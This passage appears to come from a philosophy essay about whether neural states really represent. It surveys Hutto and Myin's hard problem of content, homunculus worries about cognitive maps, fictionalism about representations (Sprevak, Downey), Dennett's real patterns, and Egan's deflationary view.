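Planning is harder to explain in this way. Someone who compares a beach holiday with a walking holiday can combine what they know in new ways, including ways that correspond to nothing they have encountered, which a stored charge does not do. It is reasonable to conclude that people represent possible holidays but, as with Nanay's example of the moved cup, this doesn't show that any particular pattern of neural activity represents them.

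### The hard problem of content

The arguments so far concern what we need in order to explain behaviour. Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin argue for a conclusion about what exists, at least in simpler forms of cognition. In *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013), they say that anyone who believes in neural representations faces a "hard problem of content", which is to explain in scientifically acceptable terms how a physical state could come to have content. Their argument has roughly this form:

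1. A state has content only if it presents things as being a certain way, and so can be true or false, or accurate or inaccurate.
2. The only kind of information that natural science finds in basic cognition is covariation, in which one state varies reliably with another.
3. Covariation is not content.
4. Nothing else in basic cognition turns covariation into content.
5. So basic cognition has no content.

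"Basic cognition" here includes much of perception and skilled action, in humans and other animals. Hutto and Myin accept that people who have learned a language and its shared standards of correctness can have thoughts with content. For example, they deny that a monkey's visual system has content, but accept that the beliefs of the scientist who studies it do.

Defenders of teleosemantics already accept premise 3, which is why they add biological function to information, but they reject premise 4. On their view, when V1 fills in a gap that falls on the blind spot, its activity is inaccurate because its function is to guide behaviour towards what is there. Hutto and Myin agree that evolution gives animals functions, and that these help to explain what an animal's responses are directed at. But they deny that this amounts to content, since a heart can fail to perform its function without misrepresenting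 anything.

Misrepresentation differs from the failure of an organ such as the heart or lungs because the visual system can produce many different states, each of which suits a different condition in the world. Activity that signals an unbroken bar is appropriate to one scene, and activity that signals a gap is appropriate to another. Lungs have no comparable range of states. This explanation is better than saying that a heart fails when it is damaged, whereas V1 can misrepresent a bar without being damaged. Healthy lungs also fail to supply oxygen in a room that contains none, and they are not mistaken about the air.

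Hutto and Myin also object, against teleosemantics, that biology does not settle what a state represents. When a frog snaps at a fly, one could say that the state in its brain means "fly", "food" or "small dark moving thing". If these nearly always occurred together where frogs evolved, natural selection would not have favoured responding to one over responding to another. Yet the descriptions differ in meaning, and which one is correct determines whether a frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake. Neander, Millikan and Shea each offer a rule for choosing between such descriptions. These rules can conflict, which is some evidence for the objection, although one of the rules may be right.

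The argument's strength depends on how much premise 1 requires. If content only requires a condition under which a state is accurate, teleosemantics has a plausible account of how neural states get it. If content also requires presenting something in one way rather than another, as food rather than as a fly, the account is less secure. Realists can reasonably prefer the weaker requirement, since nobody expects a burst of firing in MT to have content as precise as a sentence's. They then have to accept that some simple devices have content, because the metal strip in a thermostat also has states that suit different conditions.

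Hutto and Myin also need to explain basic cognition without representations. They appeal to an animal's history of interactions with its surroundings, in its own life and in the evolution of its species. This can explain why a frog snaps at small dark things, but not what happens inside it between seeing one and snapping. To explain that, they need a mechanism, and they have to show that it will contain nothing that deserves to be called a representation.

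### Who reads the map?

A much older worry is that representations explain intelligence only by assuming it. A street map is useless without someone who can read it. If a map in a rat's brain also needs a reader, that reader has to be intelligent, and we would have to explain its intelligence too. Philosophers call such a reader a homunculus, or little man. If the homunculus works by reading a map of its own, it needs a further homunculus, and so on without end.

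Guest and Martin (2025), in *Are Neurocognitive Representations ‘Small Cakes’?*, bring this charge against the cognitive map. Their title comes from Dretske's remark that a recipe for cake can't include a cake, however small, among its ingredients. People make ordinary maps by surveying a landscape, and the maps help us because we can interpret them. Guest and Martin think that with cognitive maps, it is usually the scientist who does the surveying and interpreting. Researchers choose landmarks, find neural activity that correlates with them, and read the correlations as a map.

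They also argue that the notion of a cognitive map doesn't explain how an animal navigates, because the term is sometimes just another name for the ability to find one's way and sometimes for the contents of the hippocampus. Place cells don't explain navigation either, because a theory has to explain their firing too. Finding more correlations would not help, since even the temperature of a brick in an outside wall correlates with the weather.

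Guest and Martin quote Russell Epstein and colleagues, who say that a cognitive map is useful only if the animal can connect positions on the map with features it can perceive and can plan a route. According to Guest and Martin, researchers have yet to find the mechanisms for these abilities.

Guest and Martin aim this criticism at particular theories and do not conclude that there are no representations. They don't ask scientists to abandon the cognitive map, but they want anyone who keeps it to say whether it is an observation, an ability, the function of a brain area or a theory. If it is a theory, it should specify the vehicle and the operations the brain performs on it.

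The usual defence against the regress is that inner readers are harmless if they get progressively simpler. Figdor, in *The Fallacy of the Homuncular Fallacy*, traces this defence to Jerry Fodor, Daniel Dennett and William Lycan, and describes three conditions on a good explanation of a mental ability:

- The parts have different abilities from the whole.
- Their abilities are simpler.
- We can explain each part by still simpler parts, until we reach parts that need no intelligence at all.

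A map that meets these conditions is fairly easy to imagine. Suppose a corridor passes through places A, B, C and D, with food at D and a dead end X leading off B. The rat has one cell for each place, and cells for adjoining places are connected. When the rat is hungry, cell D sends a signal that loses half its strength at each connection. The signal's strength is 1 at D, 1/2 at C, 1/4 at B, and 1/8 at A and X. At each place, the rat moves to the adjoining place whose cell has the strongest signal. From B it can go to A, C or X, and it goes to C because 1/2 is greater than 1/8.

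This is only an illustration, and real rats may not work this way. It also leaves out how the connections form and how the rat recognises where it is. But it shows that a system can use a map without anyone inside it reading the map, because the cells pass on signals and picking the strongest one requires no understanding of mazes.

Guest and Martin reject a stronger version of this defence, Dennett's claim that if a computer program works, we can be certain it contains no remaining homunculi. They reply that buying a cake also produces a cake but doesn't explain baking. A program may work only because people have labelled its data or chosen its problems. A model may also require an impossible amount of computation. For example, a model of foraging might find the shortest round trip through 20 places by checking every possible order. Checking all of the roughly 6 × 10¹⁶ orders at a million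 a second would take about 1,900 years. If the modeller makes the problem manageable by choosing a few sensible routes in advance, the model leaves out part of the intelligence it was supposed to explain.

This objection to Dennett's claim is sound, but the basic defence still holds. The regress ends when a description of each step shows that a simple part could perform it in a realistic amount of time. The corridor example passes this test, but many theories that mention cognitive maps do not give enough detail to apply it.

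An eliminativist may say that the corridor example proves too much, because the connections and signals now look like a set of relays. A realist can answer, as Gładziejewski and Miłkowski do about their maze, that the rat's success still depends on how well the map matches the corridor. The defence against the regress shows that maps in the brain do not need readers, but it leaves open whether their content explains anything.

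Figdor doubts that the parts of the mind have to be simpler than the whole. Scientists often attribute the same ability to a whole and to its parts without making the explanation empty. A piano string, for example, vibrates partly because its molecules vibrate. In their 1981 model of learning, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto likewise attribute prediction to whole animals and suggest that groups of neurons may predict too. Figdor thinks this is acceptable if we have some prior grasp of the ability and a mathematical model we can use to determine when something really has it. On this view, a homunculus that predicts could be a respectable part of an explanation, but one that reads maps would need an equally precise model of map reading, which is much what Guest and Martin ask for.

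## Instrumentalism and fictionalism: keeping the talk without the belief

Neuroscientists would struggle to describe their experiments without saying that MT represents motion or that the hippocampus contains a map. Someone who doubts that neural states have contents might therefore keep talking this way without the belief that usually goes with it. Instrumentalists and fictionalists both do this, but they disagree about what representational sentences are for.

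Drayson (2021), in *What we talk about when we talk about mental states*, distinguishes two features of ordinary factual talk. The sentences describe the world, so they can be true or false, and people who sincerely utter them assert that they are true. "Your cat is on my porch" normally has both features. If an adult playing with a child says "Your giraffe is on my spaceship", the sentence still describes the world and is false, but the adult isn't asserting it.

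Fictionalists think that talk of neural representations is, or should be, like the sentence about the giraffe. Traditional instrumentalists think that it doesn't describe hidden facts in the first place. Applied to "this column represents leftward motion", the views differ on three points:

- Aim: for an instrumentalist, the sentence is a tool for predicting and controlling what the monkey does. For a fictionalist, it describes the column as having a content, just as a realist thinks.
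- Truth: a traditional instrumentalist sees nothing in the sentence to be literally true or false, and looser instrumentalists set the question aside. A fictionalist thinks that the sentence is literally false, or at least declines to call it true.
- Attitude: an instrumentalist relies on the sentence as one relies on a rule of thumb. A fictionalist makes believe that it is true.

Gilbert Ryle's view of belief shows how a sentence could be useful without stating a fact. According to Joyce, in *Psychological fictionalism, and the threat of fictionalist suicide*, Ryle treated "Mary believes that it will rain" as an inference ticket, which lets us move from one fact to another. If Mary has read the forecast, for example, we might infer that she will take an umbrella. Similarly, "this column represents leftward motion" might let us expect the monkey to look left when the column fires strongly.

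Tickets are hard to use in longer pieces of reasoning. A scientist might say, "If this column represents leftward motion, the monkey's brain is misrepresenting these dots." If the first clause can't be true or false, it is hard to say what the scientist is supposing. Fictionalists don't have this problem, because ordinary logic works inside a story.

However, a useful falsehood isn't necessarily a fiction. In *Folk Stories*, Bourne and Caddick Bourne insist that a view counts as "fictionalism" only if it appeals to the notion of fiction. Joyce's example is someone who says "1+2=5" because a gunman demands it. The words are false and extremely useful, but the speaker isn't engaging with a story.

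Fictionalists can treat a claim as part of a story in two main ways. One, used in Parent's (2024) *Ontology After Folk Psychology; or, Why Eliminativists Should Be Mental Fictionalists*, is to add a prefix. "Santa Claus wears a red suit" becomes "According to common folklore, Santa Claus wears a red suit", which is literally true and doesn't commit anyone to Santa's existence. A neuroscientist could likewise believe that *according to the representational story about MT*, a column represents leftward motion. The other way is to leave the sentence unchanged and treat the speaker as only pretending to assert it, as a storyteller does.

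Stories also leave some questions unanswered. Joyce doubts that there is any answer to whether Cinderella has forty-six chromosomes. A fictionalist could likewise doubt that there is an answer to whether a certain column in MT represents motion or depth, and could add whichever detail is useful. Parent regards this freedom as a possible advantage. But researchers who ask whether place cells represent a rat's location or its route seem to be trying to discover something, and a fictionalist has to explain what they could discover beyond facts about firing and behaviour.

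### Describing how scientists speak, or advising them

Hermeneutic fictionalists claim that people already use a given kind of talk as a fiction. If they are right, speakers are not making a mistake, because they never meant to commit themselves to its literal truth. Revolutionary fictionalists recommend that people start using the talk as a fiction, which implies that those who now speak literally are making a mistake.

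Parent calls the hermeneutic claim "empirically risky" because it needs evidence about how people speak. Neuroscientists don't feel that they are pretending when they write that MT represents motion. Joyce answers this sort of worry by arguing that people can make believe without noticing. If someone says a sentence every day but would deny it if asked seriously enough, we might say that she has been treating it as make-believe all along.

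This test would be hard to apply in a laboratory. A neuroscientist who is asked what she meant by "represents" might reply, "I only mean that the firing tracks motion and affects the monkey's choice." She could give that answer whether she had been speaking within a fiction or using "represents" in a weak sense that made her original sentence literally true.

A revolutionary fictionalist can ignore this difficulty, but has to show that the new practice would be better than literal belief or plainer language. Joyce points out that the advice may be good for some people and bad for others. It is also hard to follow alone. Someone who pointed at a fire and said, "Here is the phlogiston escaping" would seem to be asserting an outdated theory of combustion, whatever she privately intended. Similarly, if one laboratory decided to treat representations as fictions, its readers would probably take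 its papers literally.

Parent suggests that fictionalists can avoid such misunderstandings by openly stating their translation rule. He applies his rule only where the talk is indispensable in practice. Elsewhere, "Beliefs exist" keeps its normal meaning, so a fictionalist can deny it without contradicting what she says in other settings. The same restriction would let a neuroscientist write "MT represents motion" in a report on an experiment and "there are no neural representations" in a philosophical essay.

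### Dennett's intentional stance and real patterns

Daniel Dennett's account of belief is the best-known view that philosophers have called "instrumentalism", although it also defends a kind of realism. In Dennett's terms, we take the intentional stance towards something when we treat it as an agent with beliefs and desires and predict that it will do what makes sense given those beliefs and desires. If you throw a brick at someone, you can predict that they will duck, because they will see it coming and won't want it to hit them. Nobody could make this prediction by tracing the light from the brick to the eye and the signals from the eye to the muscles.

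Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, illustrates the savings with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every step, a cell with exactly three neighbours on will be on, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and any other cell will be off. In principle, one could build a chess-playing computer out of such cells, though a self-reproducing version would need about 10¹³ of them. There are three ways to predict what it will do next:

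- The physical stance applies the rule to every cell. It never fails, but it takes an enormous amount of calculation.
- The design stance treats the cells as a computer and works out what its program will do. This fails if stray cells damage the machine.
- The intentional stance treats it as a chess player and looks for its best move. This is the quickest method and the riskiest, since the program may play badly.

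Dennett thinks the intentional stance works because it picks out real patterns. He explains what makes a pattern real using pictures of 900 black and white dots. Sending a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits, but if the dots form alternating black and white bars with some random errors, there may be a shorter description. Suppose describing the bars takes 50 bits and giving the position of each wrong dot takes 10. A picture with 20 wrong dots then takes 250 bits. On Dennett's definition, data contain a pattern if some description of them is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, even if nobody ever finds that description.

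By this definition, a pattern exists whether or not anyone notices it. But the same data can contain several patterns, and people with different purposes may reasonably use different ones. Two people betting on the next dot can both make money, one by using simple bars and accepting many errors, the other by using a more complicated pattern with fewer errors.

Dennett extends this to people. Two observers might attribute somewhat different beliefs and desires to a woman called Ella, and so disagree about what she will order for dinner. Each might be right on some occasions when the other is wrong, with no pattern in the errors that would help either improve. Dennett holds that there would then be no deeper fact about which observer had found her real beliefs. Donald Davidson had compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which give different numbers for the same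 temperature. Dennett thinks this comparison understates the disagreement, because the rival interpretations of Ella make conflicting predictions.

Whether this is realism depends partly on what one thinks of abstract objects. Dennett compares beliefs to centres of gravity, which are points rather than pieces of matter. Peter Smith objected that centres of gravity are only useful fictions, while Fred Dretske objected that they are perfectly real. Dennett replies that they are good abstractions because they help us describe real forces. He contrasts them with his "lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he has ever lost, which is equally well defined but useless.

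In *Artifactual selves*, Dennett speaks of a "theorist's fiction", but his examples are the Equator and centres of gravity, which he calls abstractions rather than illusions. Joyce therefore thinks it is a mistake to classify him as a fictionalist. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett calls his position "mild realism", but at the end he lets readers who still find the words "realism" and "instrumentalism" helpful choose between them.

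Dennett is not a traditional instrumentalist, because he thinks statements about beliefs can be true. He is also less of a realist than someone who thinks there must always be a fact about exactly what Ella believes. "Mild realism" seems a fair name for this combination, as long as we remember that the patterns are mainly in what people do and are disposed to do. Such a pattern does not require a separate vehicle in the brain for each belief.

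We can apply the same test to MT. "This column represents leftward motion" summarises a long list of recordings and choices, so it picks out a real pattern. The same is true of the causal description, "this column fires most when dots move left, and its firing makes the monkey more likely to look left". To support realism about content, the representational description would have to capture something that the causal one leaves out, such as what two brains have in common when they solve the same task with different kinds of neural activity.

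### Sprevak's case for a fiction about the brain

Most fictionalists about the mind have written about everyday talk of beliefs and desires. Sprevak (2013), in *Fictionalism about Neural Representations*, considers applying the view to cognitive science. Fictionalism promises to avoid the problem of naturalising representations, which Hutto and Myin call the hard problem of content. If there are no neural representations, nobody has to explain how they get their content. Eliminativists also avoid the problem, but they may have to give up useful ways of talking that fictionalists hope to keep.

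Some philosophers doubt that the problem is a good reason to give up realism. *From Explanatory Success to Cautious Realism*, an essay in an online symposium, compares representations with genes and species. It argues that scientists adopt such posits because they are fruitful, and philosophers then try to work out what they are, but the explanations are legitimate whether or not the philosophers succeed. This is a reasonable defence of using the posits, but a fictionalist can accept it and still ask whether their usefulness is a reason to believe in them.

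Drayson argues that fictionalism about beliefs and desires has weak foundations. The usual arguments against beliefs work only if beliefs are sentence-like states inside the head, and there are many other accounts of what they are. Even if there were no beliefs, talk of them might be a mistake rather than a fiction. The first objection does not apply to neural representations, which are internal states by definition, but the second does. A fictionalist about neural representations needs to show that pretending they exist is better than correcting the error.

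Sprevak himself raises two serious objections to fictionalism. One is that it doesn't avoid the problem of naturalising representations. The problem might return because a story has content, and so do the thoughts of the scientists who tell it. If those thoughts get their content from neural representations, the fictionalist still needs the representations that the fiction was supposed to replace.

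The fictionalist also has to explain why one pretence is better than another. Scientists pretend that a certain column represents leftward motion, and pretending that it represents rightward motion would mislead them. The difference presumably depends on the correlations, functions and uses that theories of content appeal to. But the fictionalist has an easier task than the realist, because the fictionalist only has to show that these facts make a pretence useful, not that they constitute content.

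Sprevak also objects that fictional representations cannot play the explanatory role that cognitive science needs. Sherlock Holmes can't be the reason the police caught a real thief. Likewise, if nothing in the monkey's brain represents leftward motion, such a representation can't be the reason the monkey looked left.

Dennett can say that contents explain behaviour, because he thinks that to find a predictive pattern in beliefs is to find a causal power. For example, the meaning of a restaurant's "Free Lunch" sign predicts the crowd it will draw in New York or Tokyo better than the colour of its lettering does. A fictionalist can't give this answer, and has to say that the firing explains the monkey's choice and that the story about content only helps us find the relevant firing. If so, the contents explain nothing, and cognitive scientists who offer them as explanations are claiming more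 than they are entitled to.

Realists can turn this into an inference to the best explanation. If representational theories succeed, the simplest explanation is that representations exist. A fictionalist who accepts the same kind of inference elsewhere in cognitive science needs a special reason to reject it here.

### Downey on predictive processing

Adrian Downey tried to supply such a reason in 2018. His test case was predictive processing, on which the brain tries to reduce the errors in its predictions. The theory borrows its central terms from Bayes' rule:

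P(h | e) = P(e | h) × P(h) / P(e)

Here h is a hypothesis and e is the evidence. The prior, P(h), is how probable the hypothesis was before the evidence. The likelihood, P(e | h), is how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. The posterior, P(h | e), is how probable the hypothesis is given the evidence.

Suppose an animal with a spotted coat crosses your street, where 999 in 1,000 animals are cats and the other is a leopard. If 1% of cats and 90% of leopards look like this, the posterior probability of a leopard is 0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.00999), or about 8%, so the animal is probably a cat.

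Downey goes through five posits of the theory and offers a description of each that does not mention representation:

| Posit | What theorists usually take it to represent | Downey's alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction signal | The input that the next level down should receive | A signal that covaries with activity at neighbouring levels |
| Error signal | A mismatch between the prediction and the input | A signal of the same kind, travelling upwards |
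| Prior | How probable a hypothesis is beforehand | A bias that evolution and experience have left in the system |
| Likelihood | How probable the evidence is under a hypothesis | Another such bias |
| Posterior | The most probable cause of the input, such as a cat | A state that puts the animal in direct contact with its surroundings |

The alternatives for the two signals rely on Ramsey's argument about relays. Each signal passes only between neighbouring levels, so Downey sees no need to say that it stands for anything in the outside world. He doesn't think teleosemantics can help, because it explains what a representation means once we have decided that the state is a representation. He compares priors and likelihoods to the pump in his garden fountain, which keeps most of the water in the bottom bowl. The pump biases where the water goes without representing where it should be.

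Much of this comes from the philosopher Nico Orlandi, but Orlandi still counts the winning hypothesis as a representation because it concerns distant things such as cats, can occur when they are absent, and is used by the brain to plan. Downey replies that this assumes cognition takes place wholly inside the brain. If the body and its surroundings are also parts of the mind, the animal may be in direct contact with the cat. He also denies that planning must by definition involve representations.

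This is the weakest of the five eliminations. Someone who doesn't already think that the mind extends beyond the brain has little reason to accept it. Direct contact with a cat also doesn't explain how an animal could prepare for a cat that isn't there. Downey limits his conclusion to perception, action and cognition without language, and accepts that thinking in language probably involves representations.

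He also concedes that some explanations in predictive processing need representational terms, especially when they describe the brain as a whole. He treats the representational description of any of the five posits as a fiction wherever theorists find that description indispensable.

Downey shows how a fiction can track facts by describing a child who pretends that a bubble machine is the Death Star and that the bubbles are spaceships escaping. A bubble that pops is a destroyed ship, and one that floats over the garden fence has escaped. The child can't decide how many ships escape, because that depends on the real bubbles. Downey thinks that scientists who pretend that the brain makes predictions can likewise keep track of real causes without following every neuron.

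He supports this by comparing three diagrams, one of a single neuron, one of signals between brain areas, and one that labels such signals "predictions" and "errors". He argues that they show the same kind of causal process in less and less detail. Theorists also tend to stop using representational words as they add detail. For instance, they say that the brain estimates how precise its error signals are, but they explain how this happens in terms of receptors that make neurons more or less responsive.

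Downey responds to the inference to the best explanation by offering two explanations of the theory's success. Either the brain is a representational Bayesian computer, or it merely resembles one in certain important respects. He thinks both explain the success equally well, but prefers the second, fictionalist explanation because the posits don't require representations and because nobody has solved the hard problem of content. He adds that realists wrongly assume that anything indispensable to an explanation must exist.

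He is right about that assumption. People have limited memories and can't follow billions of neurons, so they might need a simplification to understand the brain, even if a being with a better memory would not. Scientists rely on idealised models for similar reasons. So something can be indispensable for our knowledge without existing. But this shows only that the realist's inference is not a proof. The same point applies equally to electrons, so it can't be the special reason the fictionalist needs. That reason has to come from Downey's eliminations and from the hard problem, and realists dispute both.

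Downey's claim that the brain *resembles* a representational computer is also incomplete. In his game, adapted from Arnon Levy's work on information in biology, signals must go from a sender to a receiver and change the receiver's state, while what they carry stays the same. These rules don't specify what a signal is about. The child's game has a rule that connects each ship to a particular bubble, but Downey gives no rule that connects one pattern of firing to cats and another to leopards. To add one, he would have to mention how the patterns relate to cats and leopards and how the animal uses them. A realist could then say that these relations make the patterns representations.

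Downey therefore answers part of Sprevak's challenge. Fictions can help scientists find and describe causes, so the talk can be worth keeping even if it is false. He doesn't show that fictional contents explain anything, and on his view they don't have to. He also advises researchers not to look for the neural implementation of representations they treat as fictions. If neuroscientists had followed this advice about Tolman's cognitive map, they would have had less reason to ask whether place cells mirror the layout of a maze.

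### Cognitive collapse

Fictionalists who deny that there are mental states seem to contradict themselves. To treat something as a fiction is to imagine it or make believe that it is true, and imagining is a mental state. Fictionalism about representation faces a similar problem, because a fiction is itself a representation. Critics call this "cognitive collapse".

Eliminativists face a related charge, that they must believe there are no beliefs. Patricia Churchland answered it with a parody in which someone argues that anyone who denies vital spirit must lack it, and so must be dead. Both arguments assume what the other side denies. But Joyce thinks this answer isn't enough for fictionalists, because their theory recommends make-believe, whereas eliminativism doesn't presuppose that anyone can believe it.

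Joyce offers a partial way out. When we say people are make-believing, their brains are presumably in a different state from when we say they believe. The fictionalist can call the first state M and the second B, and recommend M without accepting that it is really make-believe. Joyce admits that the theory as normally stated is then not literally correct, though something in the same spirit may be.

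Toon, in *Fictionalism and intentionality*, gives a more direct reply. He accepts that spoken and written sentences have content, and treats only inner representations as a fiction. When we say that Tom believes his train leaves at 12.03, we talk as if he had a notebook in his head with the time written in it, but we are really asserting that he behaves in certain ways, such as hurrying to the platform at 12.02. These patterns in his behaviour are real, so in one sense Tom does have a belief. Making believe could likewise consist in talking and acting in certain ways, without any inner representation.

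This removes the contradiction, but Toon still needs to explain what gives public sentences their content. Appealing to speakers' intentions would be circular if having those intentions already depends on using language. He suggests that meaning comes from social norms. A community that rewards some uses of a sound and punishes others gives the sound a role, much as a screwdriver has the role of turning screws. Toon presents this as a sketch, and it faces a familiar problem about error. A community might punish someone for using a word correctly, so correct use can't simply be whatever the community rewards.

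Someone who is a fictionalist only about neural representations can accept that people imagine and believe things. She can say that neuroscientists, as whole people, make believe that MT has contents. To show that this is incoherent, a critic would need the further premise that people can imagine things only because their brains contain representations. Many realists accept that premise, and it would also support Sprevak's objection that the problem of naturalising content returns. But the premise is a substantive theory of imagination, and it could be false on the accounts of the mind that Toon and Dennett offer.

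If the premise is true, she could still be a fictionalist about some parts of the brain. She might treat the representational contents of a monkey's area MT as fictional but accept that the brain states that let neuroscientists imagine things really do represent. She would then have to explain how those states get their content and why the same explanation doesn't apply to the monkey.

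## Egan's view: real vehicles, contents assigned for a purpose

On Egan's account, scientists discover the vehicles of neural representations but assign the contents themselves. This makes her view different from fictionalism, because a fictional object can't cause anything, and a vehicle can. Egan, in *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, a summary of her 2025 book, makes three claims:

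- Calling a state a representation does not presuppose a special relation between the state and what it is about.
- A state does not have its content essentially. The same kind of state could have had a different content, or none.
- People always attribute content for some purpose, to describe features of the mind that do not themselves have content.

These claims apply to everyday talk about beliefs as well as to neuroscience. They are compatible with many ordinary relations between brain and world, such as a neuron firing more when an edge is in view. Egan denies only that any such relation is enough to determine a definite content.

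### A device that adds 2 and 3

Egan separates vehicles from contents by describing a device that adds. Suppose that two groups of neurons, A and B, send signals to a third group, C, which always fires at the sum of their rates. When A fires at about 20 spikes per second and B at about 30, C fires at about 50. To describe this as adding 2 and 3, we need two mappings:

- The realisation function, fR, sorts physical states into types by the causal role they play. If the difference between 19 and 21 spikes per second in A doesn't matter, both rates count as a single state, s₁. B is in state s₂ and C is in state s₃.
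- The interpretation function, fI, assigns a number to each type. Here fI(s₁) = 2, fI(s₂) = 3 and fI(s₃) = 5.

The device computes addition because the same scheme works for other inputs. The states s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the vehicles, and the numbers are their mathematical content.

We could also assign 4, 6 and 10, and the device would still be adding. If we instead assigned 4, 8 and 32, by raising 2 to the power of a tenth of each firing rate, it would be multiplying, much as a slide rule multiplies numbers by adding lengths. The neurons do the same thing under every scheme. Egan accepts this sort of freedom. Some theories hold that the brain guides reaching by subtracting one vector from another, and she sees little point in asking whether neural states *really* represent those vectors. On her view, the description is justified if it captures the causal organisation that lets the animal reach.

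Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, doubts that mathematical content should be called content. Egan's book compares computational models to measurement. We map masses onto numbers, but a 7-gram stone does not represent the number 7. If neural states are related to numbers in the same way, the mapping shows how the brain is organised but gives us little reason to say that the brain represents numbers. The objection seems right, but Egan could call the numbers a mathematical description and keep the rest of her view.

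The vehicles do not depend on the choice of numbers. Egan compares them to genes, which are real even though biologists pick them out by their power to produce proteins and ignore many of their other chemical properties.

### Why an edge is only a gloss

In David Marr's 1982 theory of vision, an early stage of processing takes in the light intensity at each point of an image and works out how the intensity changes from point to point. It also smooths the image, so that random noise doesn't look like a real change. Leaving out the smoothing and using a single row of points, we can compute a simple version of Marr's function like this:

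D(x) = I(x − 1) + I(x + 1) − 2I(x)

Here I(x) is the intensity at point x. For the intensities 10, 10, 10, 30, 30, 30, the results at the four middle points are 0, 20, −20 and 0. The switch from positive to negative marks where dark changes to light.

The intensities and the results are mathematical content, which does not include the edge of an object. The same calculation could be applied to sound, and Orlandi allows that the auditory system may do something similar. When a theorist says the brain state represents an edge, she attributes what Egan calls cognitive content to it. Egan regards this attribution as a gloss, an informal description that accompanies the theory but is not part of it.

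The theory proper specifies the mathematical function, the steps that compute it and the neural structures that carry out those steps. It also has an ecological component, which consists of facts about the animal's normal surroundings, such as that sharp changes in light usually come from the edges of objects. According to Egan, the theory proper is enough to explain why the calculation helps an animal see.

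The gloss connects the calculation to seeing, which is what we wanted to explain, and helps us follow the process. It also lets us classify results as accurate or mistaken. Suppose a crisp shadow causes the activity that an edge normally causes. The theory proper describes the causal process, but the result counts as an error only under the gloss. A gloss can also come before the theory. Marr called one structure an EDGE, and Egan thinks such a name can be a placeholder for a mechanism that nobody has yet described.

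*Deflating deflationism about mental representation* argues that deflationism removes the main reason for positing representations, which was to explain something by their contents. If so, deflationism supports Hutto and Myin's view that some forms of cognition have no content. Egan agrees that content doesn't causally explain anything, and rejects Ramsey's demand that it should. She thinks a successful explanation of representation will not mention representation, just as biochemistry explains living things without mentioning a vital spirit. She is therefore closer to the eliminativists than to the realists about what belongs in a finished theory.

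### What the toad's brain cells are about

Egan's main argument for treating content as a gloss is that the natural facts don't determine content precisely enough. Neander describes a standard example in *Why I’m Not a Content Pragmatist*. Toads hunt things that are longer than they are wide and move lengthwise, as worms do. When a toad sees such a thing, T5-2 cells fire rapidly in its optic tectum, a part of the brain that processes vision, and the toad turns towards the thing. It may be a worm, a cricket or, for a large toad, a small mouse.

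The firing might mean "food" or "something worm-like". These contents give opposite verdicts on two unusual cases:

| Content of the firing | A cardboard strip that moves like a worm sets off the cells | A stunned cricket that moves sideways sets off the cells in a toad with brain damage |
|---|---|---|
| Food | Mistaken | Correct |
| Something worm-like | Correct | Mistaken |

Egan makes the same point about frogs, and thinks that the right content depends on what the theorist wants to explain. "Fly" suits an explanation of the frog's place in its environment, "food" suits an explanation of how it survives, and "small dark moving thing" suits an explanation of how its visual system works. The argument goes roughly like this:

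1. A state can misrepresent only if it has a definite accuracy condition.
2. The causes, functions and similarities to which theories of content appeal fit several accuracy conditions equally well.
3. Scientists nevertheless assign definite contents.
4. They choose between the candidates partly by what they want to explain and by what their language has words for.
5. So definite contents depend partly on people's purposes and language.

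Premise 4 mentions language because of a problem raised by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. Whenever a frog catches a fly, it also catches an undetached part of a fly, so we can't tell from the frog's behaviour which of the two its brain state is about. Egan thinks we say "fly" because our language already treats flies as things.

Hacohen and Vishne (2024), in *Neural Representations Without Original Content*, support Egan's view by appealing to scientific practice. They argue that neuroscientists routinely treat one neural state as representing several contents, and that neural representations therefore depend partly on explanatory considerations. But Neander points out that these contents need not compete. The toad's T5-2 cells also carry rough information about where the target is and help to make the toad turn, so the same firing could correctly represent what is there while misrepresenting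 its location. Multiple contents support Egan's view only when, as with the cardboard, one implies that the toad has made a particular mistake and another implies that it hasn't.

Neander also denies that all explanatory purposes count equally. An ecologist can explain the toad's place in its environment by saying that it eats prey, without supposing that the toad represents anything *as* prey. To explain how the toad sees, we should ask which features its visual system picks out, and Neander thinks they are the worm-like ones. This is a good objection to assigning a different content for every purpose. It doesn't remove the problem, because Neander acknowledges that theorists with other approaches to explaining the toad's abilities would give a different answer.

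Orlandi and Ramsey both deny that Egan's conclusion follows from indeterminacy. Orlandi argues that even if we can't say exactly what the toad's cells represent, it doesn't follow that they represent nothing, or that their content depends entirely on our interests. The way the mechanism works, and the animal and surroundings it works in, rule out most candidates. Orlandi also objects to the argument that, because the same kind of state could mean something else in another system, a state has no essential content. An aneroid barometer, for example, can serve as an altimeter or a tyre gauge, depending on what it measures and where.

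The natural way to develop this reply is to reject premise 1. The word "bald" has no exact cut-off, but it is plainly false of someone with a full head of hair. Similarly, the firing of a toad's cells could be accurate when a live cricket walks past and mistaken when damage causes it with nothing there, even if the cardboard remains an unclear case. So the argument gives good reason to think that the choice between "food" and "worm-like" is partly ours, but it doesn't show that the cells have no accuracy condition at all until somebody assigns one.

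### Do scientists need contents to find vehicles?

Contents may be harder to leave out of the theory than Egan thinks. Mace and Roskies point out that nothing about a signal in the brain marks it as a vehicle. Experimenters have to choose a variable, such as the direction of dots on a screen, and look for activity that varies with it. They provisionally take the activity to represent that variable, and further experiments may lead them to revise the content, the function or the vehicle. For example, they might first take the vehicle to be the firing rate of one cell, and later decide that it is the timing of spikes or activity across a circuit. Mace and Roskies conclude that Egan can't be a realist about vehicles while leaving contents outside the theory. They suspect that she leaves contents out only to avoid explaining where they come from.

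Egan, in *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, answers that the experimental variable is distinct from the content. The relation between the variable and the neural activity is objective, usually causal, and belongs to the theory proper. It partly determines the content, but she thinks explanatory purposes have to determine the rest. She agrees that a provisional content can guide research. A scientist might guess that some cells represent edges, find out exactly what they respond to, and then revise the guess. But a content doesn't become part of the finished theory just because it helped someone discover a vehicle.

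This is a good answer, because the researchers who stimulated MT had to know which direction of motion made the neurons at each site fire most, but not whether those neurons could misrepresent it. Egan adds that theorists want their theories to hold even in surroundings where the original gloss would not apply. Marr's calculation, for instance, works the same way on a screen of random dots as on a view of a room.

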